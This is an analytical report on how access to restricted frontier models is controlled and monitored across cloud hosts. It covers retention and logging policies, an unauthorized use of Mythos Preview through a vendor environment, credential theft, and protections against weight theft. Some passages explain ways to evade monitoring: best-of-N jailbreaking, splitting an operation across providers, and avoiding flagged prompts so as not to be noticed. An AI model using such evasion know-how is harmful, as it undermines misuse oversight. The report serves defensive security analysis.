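How much traffic is logged from OpenAI's flagship models depends on the cloud that hosts them. On Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag, for up to 30 days. On Google Cloud, Google logs all prompts and responses for the same period. It keeps them in the United States, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Google can turn off logging for a project if OpenAI approves, but an exemption on OpenAI's own API doesn't apply on Google Cloud. An investigator who discovers a new method of attack could search up to 30 days of complete records on Google Cloud, but only the requests that classifiers had already flagged on Bedrock.

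Google also treats its own restricted model differently from Anthropic's. For the version of Gemini 4 Argon without cyber guardrails, Google may log traffic in the customer's environment for up to 30 days and run automated checks. Its staff can review flagged prompts only if the customer signed up under Google's standard online terms. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt by default. These agreements probably cover many of the largest and best-known customers. Such customers are less likely to be fraudulent, but they have more employees who could misuse the model.

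Safeguards can also work differently across platforms in routine use. Anthropic's own API has a setting that falls back to a weaker model when a Fable request is blocked. Neither Foundry nor the Google-managed service supports this setting, so customers there have to write their own code to resend the request.

These differences could help an attacker who spreads an operation over several accounts. Google would see one part, AWS another and Anthropic a third, and each part might look like ordinary security work. Anthropic could combine the data it receives directly with the data it gets from Foundry and Google, but it would need AWS's help to add the prompts from Bedrock.

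### Data retention and confidentiality

Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for Mythos-class models on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its main reason is that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In "best-of-N" jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. A classifier that checks each prompt separately and then discards it could miss the pattern. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also consist of requests that each look harmless.

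By default, no Anthropic employee can open a conversation that the company has retained. A small group of approved reviewers can do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags the conversation. A log records each time they do, and they can't alter it. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it.

Many customers still can't accept this. A law firm's prompts may contain privileged documents, and a bank's may contain information that would move a share price. When a security team asks Mythos to examine its software, the answers may list ways to break into the company. A month's worth of such answers would be valuable to a thief wherever they were stored.

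The conflict was sharpest on Amazon's Bedrock, which customers had chosen partly because model developers never saw their prompts. At launch, customers could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only if they let AWS send their data to Anthropic. In a critique quoted by InfoQ, the cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued that this removed the whole value of Bedrock as a neutral intermediary between companies and model developers. He also worried that US authorities could use the CLOUD Act to demand European customers' data from Anthropic. Amazon is also an American company, so European Bedrock customers already faced some of that risk, but sharing the data meant the authorities could seek it from either company.

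Health organisations had a more immediate problem, because US law requires them to have a special contract with any company that handles patients' records. Many had one with AWS, but it was unclear whether they could get one with Anthropic for data that arrived through Bedrock. AWS also introduced the new retention setting at the same time as the models, so customers had no time to prepare.

AWS has since stopped this sharing. Its own staff now review flagged traffic from Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and the data doesn't leave AWS. This answers Farris's main objection, but a law firm whose duties forbid it to let any outsider read its files could still object.

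### Anthropic's limit on Bedrock customers

In October 2026, Anthropic restricted its verification program on Bedrock to customers exempt from data retention for Fable 5.1. It said that the program requires human review of automated safety flags by default and that Bedrock didn't yet support such review.

The explanation seems to contradict AWS's documentation, which describes human review by AWS staff. AWS had probably set up this review only for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the two models it lists, but the program also covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet. Or Anthropic may have wanted its own reviewers to handle the program's flags.

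Oddly, the rule excluded Bedrock customers that were willing to have their prompts stored and reviewed but admitted those with an exemption from storage. Anthropic grants these exemptions itself and presumably chooses customers it trusts, so the rule may have been reasonable as a temporary solution. But it meant that the program's Bedrock members, who had looser safeguards than the public, also weren't monitored in the way Anthropic considers necessary for detecting sophisticated misuse. Classifiers could still block individual requests, and customers could study their own logs.

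It is unclear whether the limit still applies. Anthropic said in October that it was working to open the program to all Bedrock customers, but in early November AWS still listed human review only for the two Fable models. The GovCloud launch brought new Bedrock customers into the program, but they may have joined with exemptions. Customers without an exemption can use Claude Platform on AWS instead, where Anthropic keeps the data.

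### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

In September 2026, Anthropic proposed a way to monitor customers without holding their data. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says Anthropic designed the system, known as EFS, with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system.

EFS has three parts, and customers can choose which to use. They can store prompts and answers in their own Amazon, Microsoft or Google cloud account, and they can encrypt the data with keys they control. They can also choose fully automated review, in which Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse and alerts the customer's security team, so no Anthropic employee has to read the prompts. The service is free, but customers pay their cloud provider to store and move the data.

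With these options, the bank in the earlier example would keep a month of the engineer's requests in its own storage. If the engineer began building malware through a series of innocent-looking questions, the software could detect the pattern and alert the bank's security staff. They already have permission to see the bank's confidential information, and they can ask the engineer about the requests.

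This works well against a dishonest employee or a stolen password, because the company wants to catch the person responsible. But a front company that got through vetting would receive the alerts about its own misuse and could ignore them. Anthropic operates the detection software, so it could presumably count a customer's alerts without reading any prompts, but it doesn't mention doing so in its announcement.

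Smaller companies may struggle to review alerts promptly, even if they are honest. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* says that customers have to staff the alert queue themselves. A large bank has people on duty at night, but an alert at a small software firm could sit unread all weekend.

OpenAI began testing a similar system, Private Safety Processing, with early customers in August. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the system would look for patterns across related requests without exposing the prompts to the company. Customers could store the data themselves or let OpenAI store it under encryption keys that they control. OpenAI would receive a narrowly defined safety signal, so it would learn that there was a problem even if the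 customer didn't report it.

EFS was not yet generally available in late November. On 25 November, Anthropic was still telling eligible members of the verification program that they could keep zero data retention for Mythos 5.2 until EFS was ready. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists EFS among the arrangements the company offers on its own API, so some customers there may already have it. On Bedrock, customer storage and customer keys were still plans in early November. AWS's temporary exemption for the Fable models ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep eligible customers' traffic for up to 30 days too. If EFS isn't ready on Bedrock by then, those customers will have to accept storage by AWS, stop using the models or negotiate an extension.

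### Controls by channel

Third-party applications, such as programming tools built on Claude, put another company between the customer and the model. A customer can use its verified access in such an application only if the application's maker supports Anthropic's program. The maker issues a short-lived link that connects the customer's profile to its Anthropic account. Specialized Access isn't available through these applications. The maker may see or store the prompts, and who else can do so depends on which service the maker uses to reach the model.

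The table describes Mythos-class models in October and November 2026, without retention exemptions or EFS.

| Channel | Who runs the model | Who checks the login | Who keeps prompts and answers | Who may read flagged prompts | Condition for joining the verification program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Approval for a tier |
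| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS | Anthropic, 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Approval and a linked AWS account |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | AWS, up to 30 days for Fable 5 and 5.1 | AWS staff, for Fable 5 and 5.1 | Approval, a linked account and, in October, a retention exemption |
| Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google | Google, up to 30 days, with sharing to Anthropic | Google staff; Anthropic's access unclear | Approval, a linked project, the safety addendum and data sharing |
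| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic, on its own infrastructure | Microsoft | Anthropic, 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Approval and a linked Azure subscription |
| Third-party applications | Depends on the service behind the application | The application | Depends on the service; the application may keep copies | Depends on the service | Approval, a linked profile and an application that supports the program |

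## How people without approval get access

In April 2026, a small group of people used Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks without Anthropic's approval. One of them reportedly had legitimate access to other Anthropic models through contract work, so the group did not have to pass Anthropic's customer vetting or break into a cloud host. Outsiders have also reached hosted AI models through stolen keys, an employee's mistake, or an approved user's help. All these routes let outsiders use someone else's permission, but a control that blocks one may not block another.

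### The Mythos Preview leak

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a handful of users in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos. They first used the model on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the limited preview, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person, who feared reprisal, and on documentation its reporters had seen.

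The forum was a private channel on Discord, a chat service. According to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the channel's members look for information about unreleased AI models. Their methods include using bots to search GitHub and other websites for details that developers have left unprotected.

Bloomberg's source had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models. The company that commissioned the work had given the source permission to use models and testing software. Bloomberg withheld the company's name for security reasons.

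The group still had to find Mythos. Hackers had recently stolen data from Mercor, a startup that helps developers train AI models, and the data revealed the format Anthropic used for other models' online locations. The group made an educated guess at the new model's location and reached it with the help of the contractor's access.

Knowing where a model is shouldn't be enough to use it. If the source's account is right, the vendor environment checked whether the contractor could use Anthropic's models in general, but didn't properly check whether they could use this one. Shevlane had compared hosted access to a keycard that opens only certain rooms. In this case, the contractor's access apparently also covered a model whose location Anthropic had only kept undisclosed.

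The source said the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc. Its members had avoided cybersecurity prompts and tried tasks such as building simple websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. The source also claimed that the group could use many other unreleased Anthropic models.

### What Anthropic confirmed

Anthropic told several news organisations that it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" to Mythos Preview through a vendor environment, but did not confirm that the access had occurred. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic works with a small number of outside vendors to develop its models, and had found no breach beyond the vendor environment and no damage to its own systems.

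Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin that California's state cybersecurity centre issued a week later, on 28 April, says Anthropic reported that it had revoked the access and had no other access control concerns. This comes close to confirming that the access happened, since Anthropic could only revoke access that existed. But the bulletin passes on Anthropic's account and doesn't mention any inspection by state officials. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the findings of its investigation.

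SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. These are good evidence that the group could use the model, but they can't show what its members had or hadn't typed over the previous two weeks.

| Point | Who vouches for it | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders used Mythos Preview | The group | Screenshots, a live demonstration, and Anthropic's later report that it had revoked the access |
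| The route was a vendor environment | The group and, in more cautious words, Anthropic | None published |
| The access began on 7 April | The group | None published |
| The group avoided cybersecurity prompts | The group | None published |
| The group could use other unreleased models | The group | None published |
| Nothing spread beyond the vendor environment | Anthropic | None published |

The claim about harmless use needs particular caution because Bloomberg's source appears to be the contractor whose access the group used, who has good reason to play down what happened. The claim is still plausible, since people who want to keep their access will avoid conspicuous requests. But Anthropic had set Mythos Preview's classifiers to monitor cybersecurity requests without blocking them. If the vendor environment had the same settings, only the group's own restraint would have kept it from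 building an attack.

Anthropic's monitoring also seems to have missed the group. The company said it was investigating a report, which suggests that it learned of the access from journalists or their source. But it may have had earlier suspicions that it didn't disclose.

### Where the reports conflict

Most news outlets worked from Bloomberg's story, so their agreement adds little evidence. Bloomberg's account includes both the guess at the model's web address and the contractor's credentials, but other outlets differ in which they emphasise. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) puts the guess first, while The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* puts the credentials first.

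The accounts of who else got in are harder to reconcile. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a contractor who broke into the protected environment and then let colleagues in. Bloomberg reported that the others were fellow members of the Discord channel.

Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) says the users exploited shared accounts and API keys belonging to vendors with access for penetration testing. The Next Web, The Decoder and SiliconANGLE summarise the same Bloomberg report but don't mention this. If Hackread is right, account sharing was a second weakness at the vendors, because nobody can tell from a shared account's logs which person sent a request.

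Cal-CSIC counts three unauthorised users and cites only "open-source reporting" for the number. It also dates the start of the preview to 14 April, a week too late, so its other details deserve some caution.

The date the access ended is also unclear. On 23 April, Fortune's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) repeated Bloomberg's report that the group could still use the model. Anthropic had revoked the access by 28 April, so the leak lasted between two and three weeks if it began on launch day.

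### A route outside the allow-list

No published account attributes the leak to a preview customer or a cloud host. Techopedia's *Anthropic’s Locked-Down Mythos Model Hit by Access Claim* cites people familiar with the matter, who linked the activity to an external development platform rather than Anthropic's customer API. The leak is therefore poor evidence of how well Anthropic vetted its preview customers or how well Amazon, Google and Microsoft enforced the allow-list. It shows that a developer can vet every customer carefully but hold its contractors to looser rules.

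The Next Web calls the leak a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. That seems fair to the vendor, but Anthropic chooses its vendors and decides which models they can access. A customer who had to meet Anthropic's security requirements could reasonably ask why a contractor's account could access the same model on the first day.

The timing was awkward for Anthropic because it was suing the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a supply chain risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's case rested partly on the claim that it rigorously controls access to its best models.

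### Leaks of information

In March, shortly before the leak, Anthropic exposed material about Mythos, including the draft blog post that described its hacking skills. Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that the details were in a publicly accessible database. This leaked information about the model but did not let anyone run it, so Anthropic had no access to revoke.

Information can still make an access leak easier. People who hunt for unreleased models learned from the March exposure that there was a new one to look for, although there are no reports that the Discord group relied on it. By the group's account, the Mercor data was more useful.

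According to Tom's Hardware, a hacking group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and a second group, Lapsus$, used the compromise to breach Mercor. The thieves allegedly took about four terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal information. Meta then paused its contracts with Mercor. Tom's Hardware, citing TechCrunch, also mentions an allegation that LiteLLM had fake security credentials from a company called Delve. If true, this would better explain why customers trusted LiteLLM than how the hackers got in.

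A developer can't expect to keep its naming habits secret, because contractors and customers see model names every day and software often records them. It is safer for the developer to assume that outsiders know where every model is, and to refuse access to anyone without permission.

### Stolen credentials and their resale

Thieves who find a working access key can get in without help from someone inside a contractor. The best-known case is Microsoft's lawsuit against a group it calls Storm-2139. Microsoft made the case public in January 2025 and the next month named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

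According to Microsoft, members of the group collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. They altered what the services would do and sold access, along with instructions for producing harmful material, such as sexual images of celebrities who hadn't consented. Microsoft divided the network into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images.

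This division of labour makes a stolen credential more dangerous. A reseller can take a key from someone who may have no use for the model and sell it to people who want access but might not know how to find a key themselves. Many buyers can also use the same key until somebody cancels it.

Storm-2139 abused services that were on general sale. A key to a restricted model would probably sell for more, since buyers couldn't get access legally. But a limited preview has fewer accounts to steal keys from, and a sudden increase in traffic from one of them is easier to notice.

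Short-lived credentials are the most direct defence, since a stolen key soon stops working. Anthropic and OpenAI now require phishing-resistant login for some users. This protects people who sign in, but it doesn't protect a long-lived key, because a program can use the key without logging in.

### Insiders

An insider already has permission to access the system, and may misuse that access deliberately or expose it by mistake. The contractor in the Mythos case deliberately misused their access, if Bloomberg's source told the truth.

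An employee's mistake can also give outsiders access. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported in May 2025 that an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published a private API key on GitHub. The key gave access to unreleased versions of xAI's Grok models and to models the company had adapted for SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

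The leak would have done less damage if the key had expired automatically or had covered only the models the employee needed. xAI could also have cancelled the key within minutes, but the warning went to one employee, and nobody acted on it for almost two months. A developer needs a security team that receives such warnings and has the authority to cancel a key immediately.

*Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), written by the security advisory firm IANS for corporate security chiefs, gives advice after the leak that covers insiders as well as thieves. It recommends regular reviews of who can use AI vendors' systems and prompt removal of contractors who have finished their work. Both measures matter here because accounts of the leak differ on whether the contractor was still employed. The Next Web reports that the contractor was, while the extract on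 Slashdot says only that the person had done contract work.

### Approved customers who pass access on

An approved customer can also use a model on someone else's behalf. In 2020, when only approved applicants could use GPT-3, the researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis wanted to test its understanding of everyday situations. They wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that OpenAI had put off their repeated requests, so a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the experiments for them.

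The favour did no evident harm, and it gave the public an independent critique of GPT-3 that OpenAI's access list would otherwise have prevented. But a criminal with a friend at an approved company could use the same arrangement. OpenAI would have seen an approved user sending prompts, with no sign that someone else had written them.

No login method can prevent approved users from sharing their access. The developer can reduce the opportunities by limiting the number of users and forbidding sharing in contracts, but beyond that it depends on monitoring. It can look for an account that suddenly sends far more requests, is active at unusual hours, or is used to examine software its owner has no reason to study. The developer is much more likely to detect a busy resale operation this way than an occasional favour between colleagues.

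### Which control stops which route

| Route | Most direct control | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| A contractor reaches a model outside their job | A permission check on every model | Misuse by a contractor whose job includes that model |
| A thief finds a key | Short-lived credentials | Use of the key until it expires |
| A thief tricks an employee into revealing a password | Phishing-resistant login | Theft of a session after the employee has logged in |
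| An insider or customer uses the model for others | Usage monitoring | Small numbers of ordinary-looking requests |
| Any of these, once someone notices | Revocation | Use of answers the outsider already has |

On the reported facts, the most important control for Mythos would have been the first, a check that refuses every request from anyone without specific permission to use the model. It would have stopped the group even if they had guessed the model's location correctly. Short-lived credentials wouldn't have kept the contractor out for long, since someone with a valid account can get new ones. Phishing-resistant login wouldn't have helped either, as nobody is reported to have tricked the contractor.

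Monitoring could have been the second line of defence, but only if it tracked which models each person used. Classifiers that look for dangerous prompts would not flag a request for a simple website. Summer Fowler, an IANS faculty member, recommends logs that show "not just who got in, but what model they touched and why". With such a log, one harmless prompt to Mythos from a contractor assigned to other models would have been enough to raise an alarm.

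Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, argues in Hackread for deception, meaning decoys inside the system that alert its owner when an intruder touches them. His company sells this kind of product, but the idea suits this case well because a developer could create fake models at plausible locations, and anyone who guessed one of those locations would reveal themselves. Decoys would not detect misuse by an approved customer who uses only the real model.

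IANS also advises companies to find out which of their suppliers have Mythos or a similar model. A company that never applied for the preview may still depend on a supplier that uses it, and an intruder at that supplier could use the model and learn about the flaws it has found in the supplier's software.

### How the risk grows with the list

David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune that the leak "was bound to happen". About 40 companies had the model by his count, so thousands of people probably had access, and each new member of the preview made a leak more likely.

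A formula shows how quickly the risk adds up across organisations. Let p be the chance that one organisation lets an outsider in during a year, so that 1 − p is the chance that it doesn't. If leaks at different organisations are independent, the chance that all n of them avoid a leak is (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of at least one leak among 50 organisations is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). Project Glasswing had grown to about 200 organisations by June, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*, and at that size the chance is 87%. The table adds the smallest and largest of the previews described earlier, and a second column for organisations that are a tenth as likely to leak.

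| Organisations | Preview of about this size | Chance of a leak in a year if p = 1% | If p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | 18% | 2% |
| 50 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 39% | 5% |
| 200 | Mythos Preview, June 2026 | 87% | 18% |
| 650 | Google's Fairwind Program, September 2026 | 99.9% | 48% |

When p is small, the result depends mainly on n multiplied by p. A developer that cuts each organisation's risk to a tenth can admit ten times as many organisations for about the same total risk. This is a strong reason to spend money on security requirements before reducing the number of organisations.

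If the risk of a leak is spread evenly over the year, short previews are much safer. OpenAI's preview of Sol lasted 13 days, and if each of 20 organisations has a 1% chance of a leak per year, the chance of a leak in that time is only about 0.7%. But the risk may be higher at the start of a preview. The Mythos leak reportedly began on the first day, when curiosity was highest and the access rules were new.

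The assumption of independence is also wrong, because organisations share suppliers, login services and software. In an extreme case, 50 organisations could leak only through one shared login service with a 1% chance of failing in a year. The chance of any leak would fall from 39% to 1%, but a failure would expose all 50 at once. More often, a shared weakness adds to each organisation's own risks. If the 50 kept their separate 1% risks and also faced a 10% chance of a shared failure, the chance of at least one leak would rise to about 46%.

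Organisations also differ in p. Suppose 49 of the 50 have a risk of 0.5% and the last has a risk of 25.5%, so that the average is still 1%. The chance of at least one leak is then about 42%. Removing the weakest member would cut it to about 22%, while removing any other would hardly change it. The weakest member is hard to identify before it leaks, and a developer that relies on applicants' own statements about their security may never identify it.

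The April leak also shows why n has to include contractors. Counting only Anthropic's 50 or so preview organisations would have left out the route the group reportedly used. Adding five vendors, each with a 5% risk, raises the chance of a leak from 39% to 53%. These numbers are invented too, but they show how a few poorly controlled vendors can matter as much as dozens of customers. The count should also include the developer's own staff, as the xAI key showed.

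The risk also depends on the number of users. If 5,000 people can use a model and each has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year, the chance that at least one of them does so is again about 39%. Very few users need to be careless or dishonest, so limiting their number and removing unused accounts can reduce the risk without taking any organisation off the list.

Lindner drew a more alarming conclusion from the leak, telling Fortune that if a random Discord forum could get in, China already had. An intelligence service could certainly recruit or hack a contractor, and it would be less likely than the Discord group to show a journalist its access. But the group relied on one person with unusually convenient access, and Lindner offered no evidence that a government had found another route. Anthropic reported no other access control concerns, but that is only weak evidence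 against Lindner's claim, because Anthropic apparently missed the Discord group for two weeks.

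## How the model's weights could be stolen

Weight theft does more lasting damage than an access leak because the thief can run the model without the developer. In April 2026, Anthropic responded to a group's unauthorised use of Mythos Preview by revoking the access. If the group had copied the weight files instead, Anthropic could not have cut off its use of the model or seen what it did with it.

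### What a thief gains

A thief who runs Fable's weights on other machines can leave out the classifiers. The model may still refuse some requests because Anthropic trained it to, but the thief can retrain it until it stops refusing.

Fable 5, the public model, and Mythos 5, the restricted one, have identical weights (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026), so anyone who steals Fable's weights also gets Mythos. Keeping Mythos in very few places does little to prevent theft if Fable's weights are stored in many more.

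Not releasing a model reduces the number of copies of its weights, but they can still be stolen. In August, Anthropic reported on a stronger model that it had no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The weights of such a model still have to be on machines that Anthropic's staff can use.

Running a stolen model takes expensive hardware, though far less of it than training one does. Anthropic doesn't disclose the size of its models, but one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, barely enough to hold such a model. The server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a criminal group could rent one and a state could buy many.

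An intruder might change the weights instead of copying them. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic warned that future attacks could lead to theft or manipulation, and that someone could give a model "malign goals". Tampering with the copy that serves customers would be especially dangerous with a model like Mythos, because security teams trust it with their code.

### LLaMA and Mistral

In two earlier cases, model weights leaked after approved recipients were given copies. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, and gave the files to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the files had already spread too widely to contain. By mid-March, hobbyists were running LLaMA on laptops, and Stanford researchers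 had spent less than $600 retraining the smallest version to follow instructions.

In January 2024, an unfamiliar model called miqu-1-70b appeared on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was an old Mistral model leaked by "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". The leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a leak. Mistral lost relatively little because, by Mensch's account, it had distributed the model quite openly and had since made progress.

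Cloud previews avoid this weakness because customers never receive the weights. An employee of an approved bank can pass on answers or lend someone a login, but can't post the model itself. The cloud hosts that run the model do hold the weights, so they could leak them, roughly as the researchers who were given LLaMA could, but the hosts have much better security and far more to lose.

### RAND's five security levels

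RAND's 2024 report is the usual reference for judging how well a developer protects its weights. RAND identified 38 ways to attack them, such as stealing credentials, bribing staff, breaking into a building or tampering with a supplier's software. It estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, defined by their skill, time and money. Each of the report's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes a system that would probably stop the matching class of attacker and any weaker one.

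| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources assumed for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
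| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Budgets alone understate the gap between SL3 and SL4, because states have advantages that criminals can't easily buy, such as legal cover for their hackers and the power to intercept communications.

RAND recommended that developers keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to them. It also advised developers to harden the interfaces people use to access a model, set up insider-threat programs, hire outsiders to simulate realistic attacks, and adopt confidential computing, which protects the weights while the model runs. SL5 would need stronger measures, including physical limits on outgoing data and completely isolated networks. RAND expected SL5 to take years to reach and to require help from national security agencies.

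Public assessments since then have been informal. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The speaker acknowledged that companies don't publish this information, so the estimate is an informed guess. If it is still about right, a capable intelligence service that seriously tried to steal the weights would probably succeed.

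### What several clouds add and what they bring

Selling a model through several clouds conflicts with RAND's advice to keep few copies of the weights and let few people near them. Each host needs its own copies, usually at several sites, and has its own administrators, repair staff and suppliers. A thief needs to get past only one host's security, so a developer's weights are at most as secure as its hosts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the web forum LessWrong, made this argument in late 2025 in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*.

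Fewer companies host a copy of the weights than sell access to the model. Microsoft, for example, sells access to Mythos without needing the weights. But Anthropic rents much of its computing capacity from companies including Amazon and Google, so it would depend on their security even if it sold every model directly.

The large hosts also have big security teams, long experience of attacks by states, and hardware of their own design, which a young company would struggle to match. A commenter on Habryka's post gave the example of Nitro, the system underlying Amazon's cloud servers. AWS says Nitro gives its staff no mechanism for reading customers' data. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reviewed Nitro and found "no gaps" that would compromise that claim.

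This is good evidence about a customer who rents a server from Amazon. On Bedrock, though, Amazon's own team holds the accounts that contain Anthropic's weights, so Amazon itself is the Nitro customer. Nitro should stop a data centre technician from reading the memory, but it may not stop a Bedrock engineer.

### Two-person approval

Anthropic published its main protections for weights in May 2025, when it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) measures with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* mentions more than 100 security controls, meant mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. The company requires two people to authorise access to the weights, allows only approved software on staff computers and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

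In 2024, Anthropic said it planned to require any employee who wanted access to the weights to give a reason, confirm the request with a hardware security device and get another employee's approval. The access would be temporary, with the fewest permissions the job required. Researchers would do most of their work through tools that never touched the weights directly.

If a second person must approve access, a thief would have to corrupt or deceive two people, or take over two accounts. This protects less when the second person approves a request without checking it carefully, as may happen when an engineer is trying to end an outage at three in the morning. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights as decoys.

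More than a year later, in August 2026, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or everything they did on sensitive groups of machines, according to ai.rud.is.

### Limits on outgoing data

Weight files are so large that a slow connection can protect them. The one-terabyte model in the example above is 8 trillion bits. At 100 megabits a second, the speed of an ordinary home connection, a thief would need about 22 hours to send it out. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer would take about 93 days.

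A thief can shorten this by compressing the weights first. Storing each parameter in half a byte usually makes a model only slightly worse, and halves the time:

| Outgoing limit | One terabyte | Half a terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9 days | 5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days |

The limit helps only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. The Discord group used Mythos Preview for at least two weeks before Anthropic cut off its access. At 1 megabit a second, a thief could take about 150 gigabytes in two weeks, or 15% of the full file, and that partial copy probably wouldn't run. But xAI left its exposed key working for 59 days after GitGuardian's warning. In 59 days at that rate, a thief could take 637 gigabytes, more than the whole compressed model.

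A strict limit is practical because answers are mostly text, which takes up little space. A word fragment of English averages about four bytes, so a server that produces 10,000 fragments a second sends out roughly 0.3 megabits a second. If the server were limited to that rate, a thief would need over nine months to send out the terabyte. A thief who controlled 100 such servers could do it in about three days, so the developer also has to limit the servers' combined traffic.

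The developer also has to make exceptions to limits on outgoing data. When a host opens a new region, it needs a copy of the weights within hours or days, so approved transfers need a fast route, which an attacker would try to use. The limits don't stop someone from carrying a storage drive out of the building. On Bedrock, Anthropic must rely on Amazon to enforce any limit.

In 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary. It expected to eventually lower them enough that stealing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult.

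### Encryption while the model runs

Companies routinely encrypt files when storing and sending them. But a processor has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and someone who controls the machine might copy them from memory at that point. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts everything it writes to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, in a protected area that the machine's administrators can't read.

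The developer also needs proof that the host's machine is running approved software before it hands over the decryption key. The hardware supplies this proof through a process called attestation:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the files to the host, but keeps the key on its own key server.
2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character.
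3. The key server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the hash and the number with a secret key from its manufacturer. The number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
4. The key server verifies the signature and compares the hash with its list of approved software.
5. If both are correct, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only the protected area of that chip can open.
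6. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

If an administrator at the host adds code to copy the weights, the hash changes and the key server doesn't send the key. The graphics chips that do most of a model's calculations need the same protection, as does the link between them and the main processor. Attestation doesn't detect flaws in the approved software, because the hash still matches if the developer approved a program with a security flaw.

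Research in 2025 and 2026 found weaknesses in the hardware too. In October 2025, a team from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on current server processors from Intel and AMD. The researchers used physical access to a machine and under $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from the protected area, including the keys that sign attestations. Someone with such a key could make an unprotected machine look protected, and the developer's server would then send it the decryption key. The team showed that the same approach could undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

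In January 2026, researchers at the CISPA institute in Germany disclosed a flaw in AMD processors that a malicious host could exploit without touching the hardware. AMD could fix that flaw with an update. The weakness behind TEE.fail is harder to fix because it comes from how the chips encrypt memory. Intel and AMD both say their products aren't designed to withstand such physical attacks.

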